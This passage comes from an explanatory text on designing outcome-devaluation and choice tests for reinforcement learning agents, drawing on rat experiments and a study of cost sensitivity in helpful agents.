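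However, the average can hide a difference between the actions. An agent might collect coins to use in the shop but collect keys out of habit, and the average would then be half the effect on coins. Comparing the two copies on keys and coins separately shows which action depends on value.

### Forced choice

In many tests the animal or agent chooses directly between the two actions. If one corridor leads to a key and the other to a coin, the probabilities of choosing each corridor add up to 1, so a fall in one raises the other. The agent may have become less drawn to keys or more drawn to coins, and the choice alone does not show which.

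A general disruption can also look selective. Suppose an agent prefers keys to coins by a score gap of 2, so it chooses keys 88% of the time and coins 12%. If an unfamiliar context halves the gap, it chooses keys 73% of the time and coins 27%. The context has only made the agent less decisive, but keys appear to have lost value and coins to have gained it.

Counts in an open maze have a milder version of the problem, because an agent that stops making detours for keys has more steps left for coins. It can then collect more coins even if its response to each coin has not changed.

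The remedy is to offer each object separately, as in the junctions with an empty corridor. In the first of the 1996 experiments, Rescorla tested the lever and the chain in separate sessions, and the rats still responded less on the one whose original outcome had been paired with illness (p < 0.05). The rats could also perform the other two actions in both sessions, so they had the same alternatives each time.

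Panayi and Killcross ran both choice and single-lever tests. With two levers present, devaluation had a large effect on pressing during nine minutes of extinction (p < 0.001, 16 rats). With one lever at a time, the effect was smaller and significant only in the first three minutes (p = 0.042, 14 rats). They think the choice test is more sensitive to differences in value and also makes the levers compete. A weak effect with a single lever is therefore poor evidence that an animal ignores value, and a strong preference in a choice test probably overstates how much one action has weakened.

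Adding an empty third corridor keeps the advantage of a choice test and shows which action's score has changed. Suppose a softmax agent gives scores of 2 to the key, 2 to the coin and 0 to the empty corridor. It chooses the key and the coin 47% of the time each. If the key's score falls to 0, the agent chooses the key 11% of the time and the coin 79%. It still chooses the coin 7.4 times as often as the empty corridor, so the rise in coin choices doesn't reflect a change in the coin's score. The ratio of key choices to empty corridor choices falls from 7.4 to 1.

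The form of the test should also be familiar to the agent. Halbout and colleagues trained their rats with one lever at a time and then tested them with two, which changed the context. They note that other rats, which chose between two actions throughout training, also remained sensitive to value, so the change was probably not the main reason for that sensitivity. In a gridworld, the experimenter can train the agent at both one-object and two-object junctions.

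### When both actions decline

An agent that performs both actions less after one outcome is devalued may still be sensitive to value. *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* (Fresno, Parkes and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which rats with damage to two connected brain areas learned two actions, each for a different food. When the researchers devalued one food, the rats strongly preferred the action for the other. The researchers then swapped the foods, trained the rats for five more sessions and repeated the test. A comparison group, in which the connection between the areas was still intact on one side of the brain, again preferred the action for the valued food (p = 0.0099). The rats without a working connection showed no preference and performed both actions less.

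These rats still ate much less of the devalued food than of the other, so the devaluation had worked. Fresno and colleagues suggest that the rats could not keep track of which action now earned which food. A rat that thinks either lever might bring the food it no longer wants could reasonably respond to the food's lower value by pressing both levers less. Testing both levers shows that pressing fell on each, which a one-lever test would miss, but the result could reflect either this confusion or generalization decrement. Measuring both actions in a matched copy or group, with both outcomes still valuable, would show how much of the fall in both actions comes from the context.

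Similar outcomes can also shrink the difference between the two actions. Rescorla found a smaller difference with two flavours of water than Colwill and Rescorla had found with pellets and sucrose, mainly because the rats responded less on the action whose outcome had kept its value. The two flavours of water shared nearly all their features, so some of the aversion to one may have spread to the other. Chests and shops should therefore look different and be in different places, and the experimenter should check that the agent still visits the valuable one.

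The test also needs two actions that have never earned the same outcome. In another of the 1996 experiments, one action earned pellets and later sucrose, while the other earned sucrose and later pellets. After one food was devalued, the two actions occurred at equal rates. Rescorla's other results suggest that each action was sensitive to both foods it had earned, so the devaluation probably reduced the rates of both actions. Similarly, if an agent could open chests with coins early in training, coins might not be a clean control for keys.

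### Cost insensitivity in helpful agents

Control behaviours are also useful when the evidence is that a response persists. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, asked whether reinforcement learning agents help others for the sake of helping. They reasoned that an agent with this motive should keep helping as the cost rises. But an agent insensitive to all costs would also keep helping, so they proposed also requiring the agent to adapt to rising costs in its non-moral behaviour.

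Their environment contained a tall agent and a short agent. The tall agent could pick fruit from trees and shrubs and eat both red and yellow fruit. The short agent could eat only yellow fruit, could not reach the trees, and succeeded in only 30% of its attempts to pick from shrubs. The researchers counted it as helping when the short agent tried and failed to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent picked and dropped it, and the short agent then ate it. They made helping harder by placing a desert without fruit between the red and yellow patches.

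The tall agent's reward included a penalty for getting ahead of its partner:

own reward − β · max(own recent reward − partner's recent reward, 0)

A larger β gives the agent more reason to help. Mao and colleagues trained three tall agents, with β set to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, on deserts of sizes 0 to 15. They then froze the weights and tested the agents on sizes 0 to 20. As the desert grew, the agent with a β of 0.75 consistently helped more than the agent with a β of 0.5. The agent with a β of 0.25 stopped helping altogether once helping had a downside.

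All three agents faced the same deserts, so the unfamiliar sizes alone do not explain why they differed. But there was only one agent for each value of β, so part of the difference may be due to chance in training. The number of helpful acts per episode is also an imperfect measure of willingness to help, since a wider desert leaves time for fewer trips.

The study measured only helping, so it lacks the comparison that would rule out general insensitivity. Mao and colleagues write that they therefore cannot conclude anything yet about the agents' moral cognition, and that the agents may just be inflexible. They suspect that the tall agents would behave much the same if the short agent were absent. But removing the short agent would be a poor control on its own, because the agents always trained in pairs and being alone would be unfamiliar. A better control would keep the short agent in place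 and measure how often the tall agent crosses the same desert to fetch fruit for itself.
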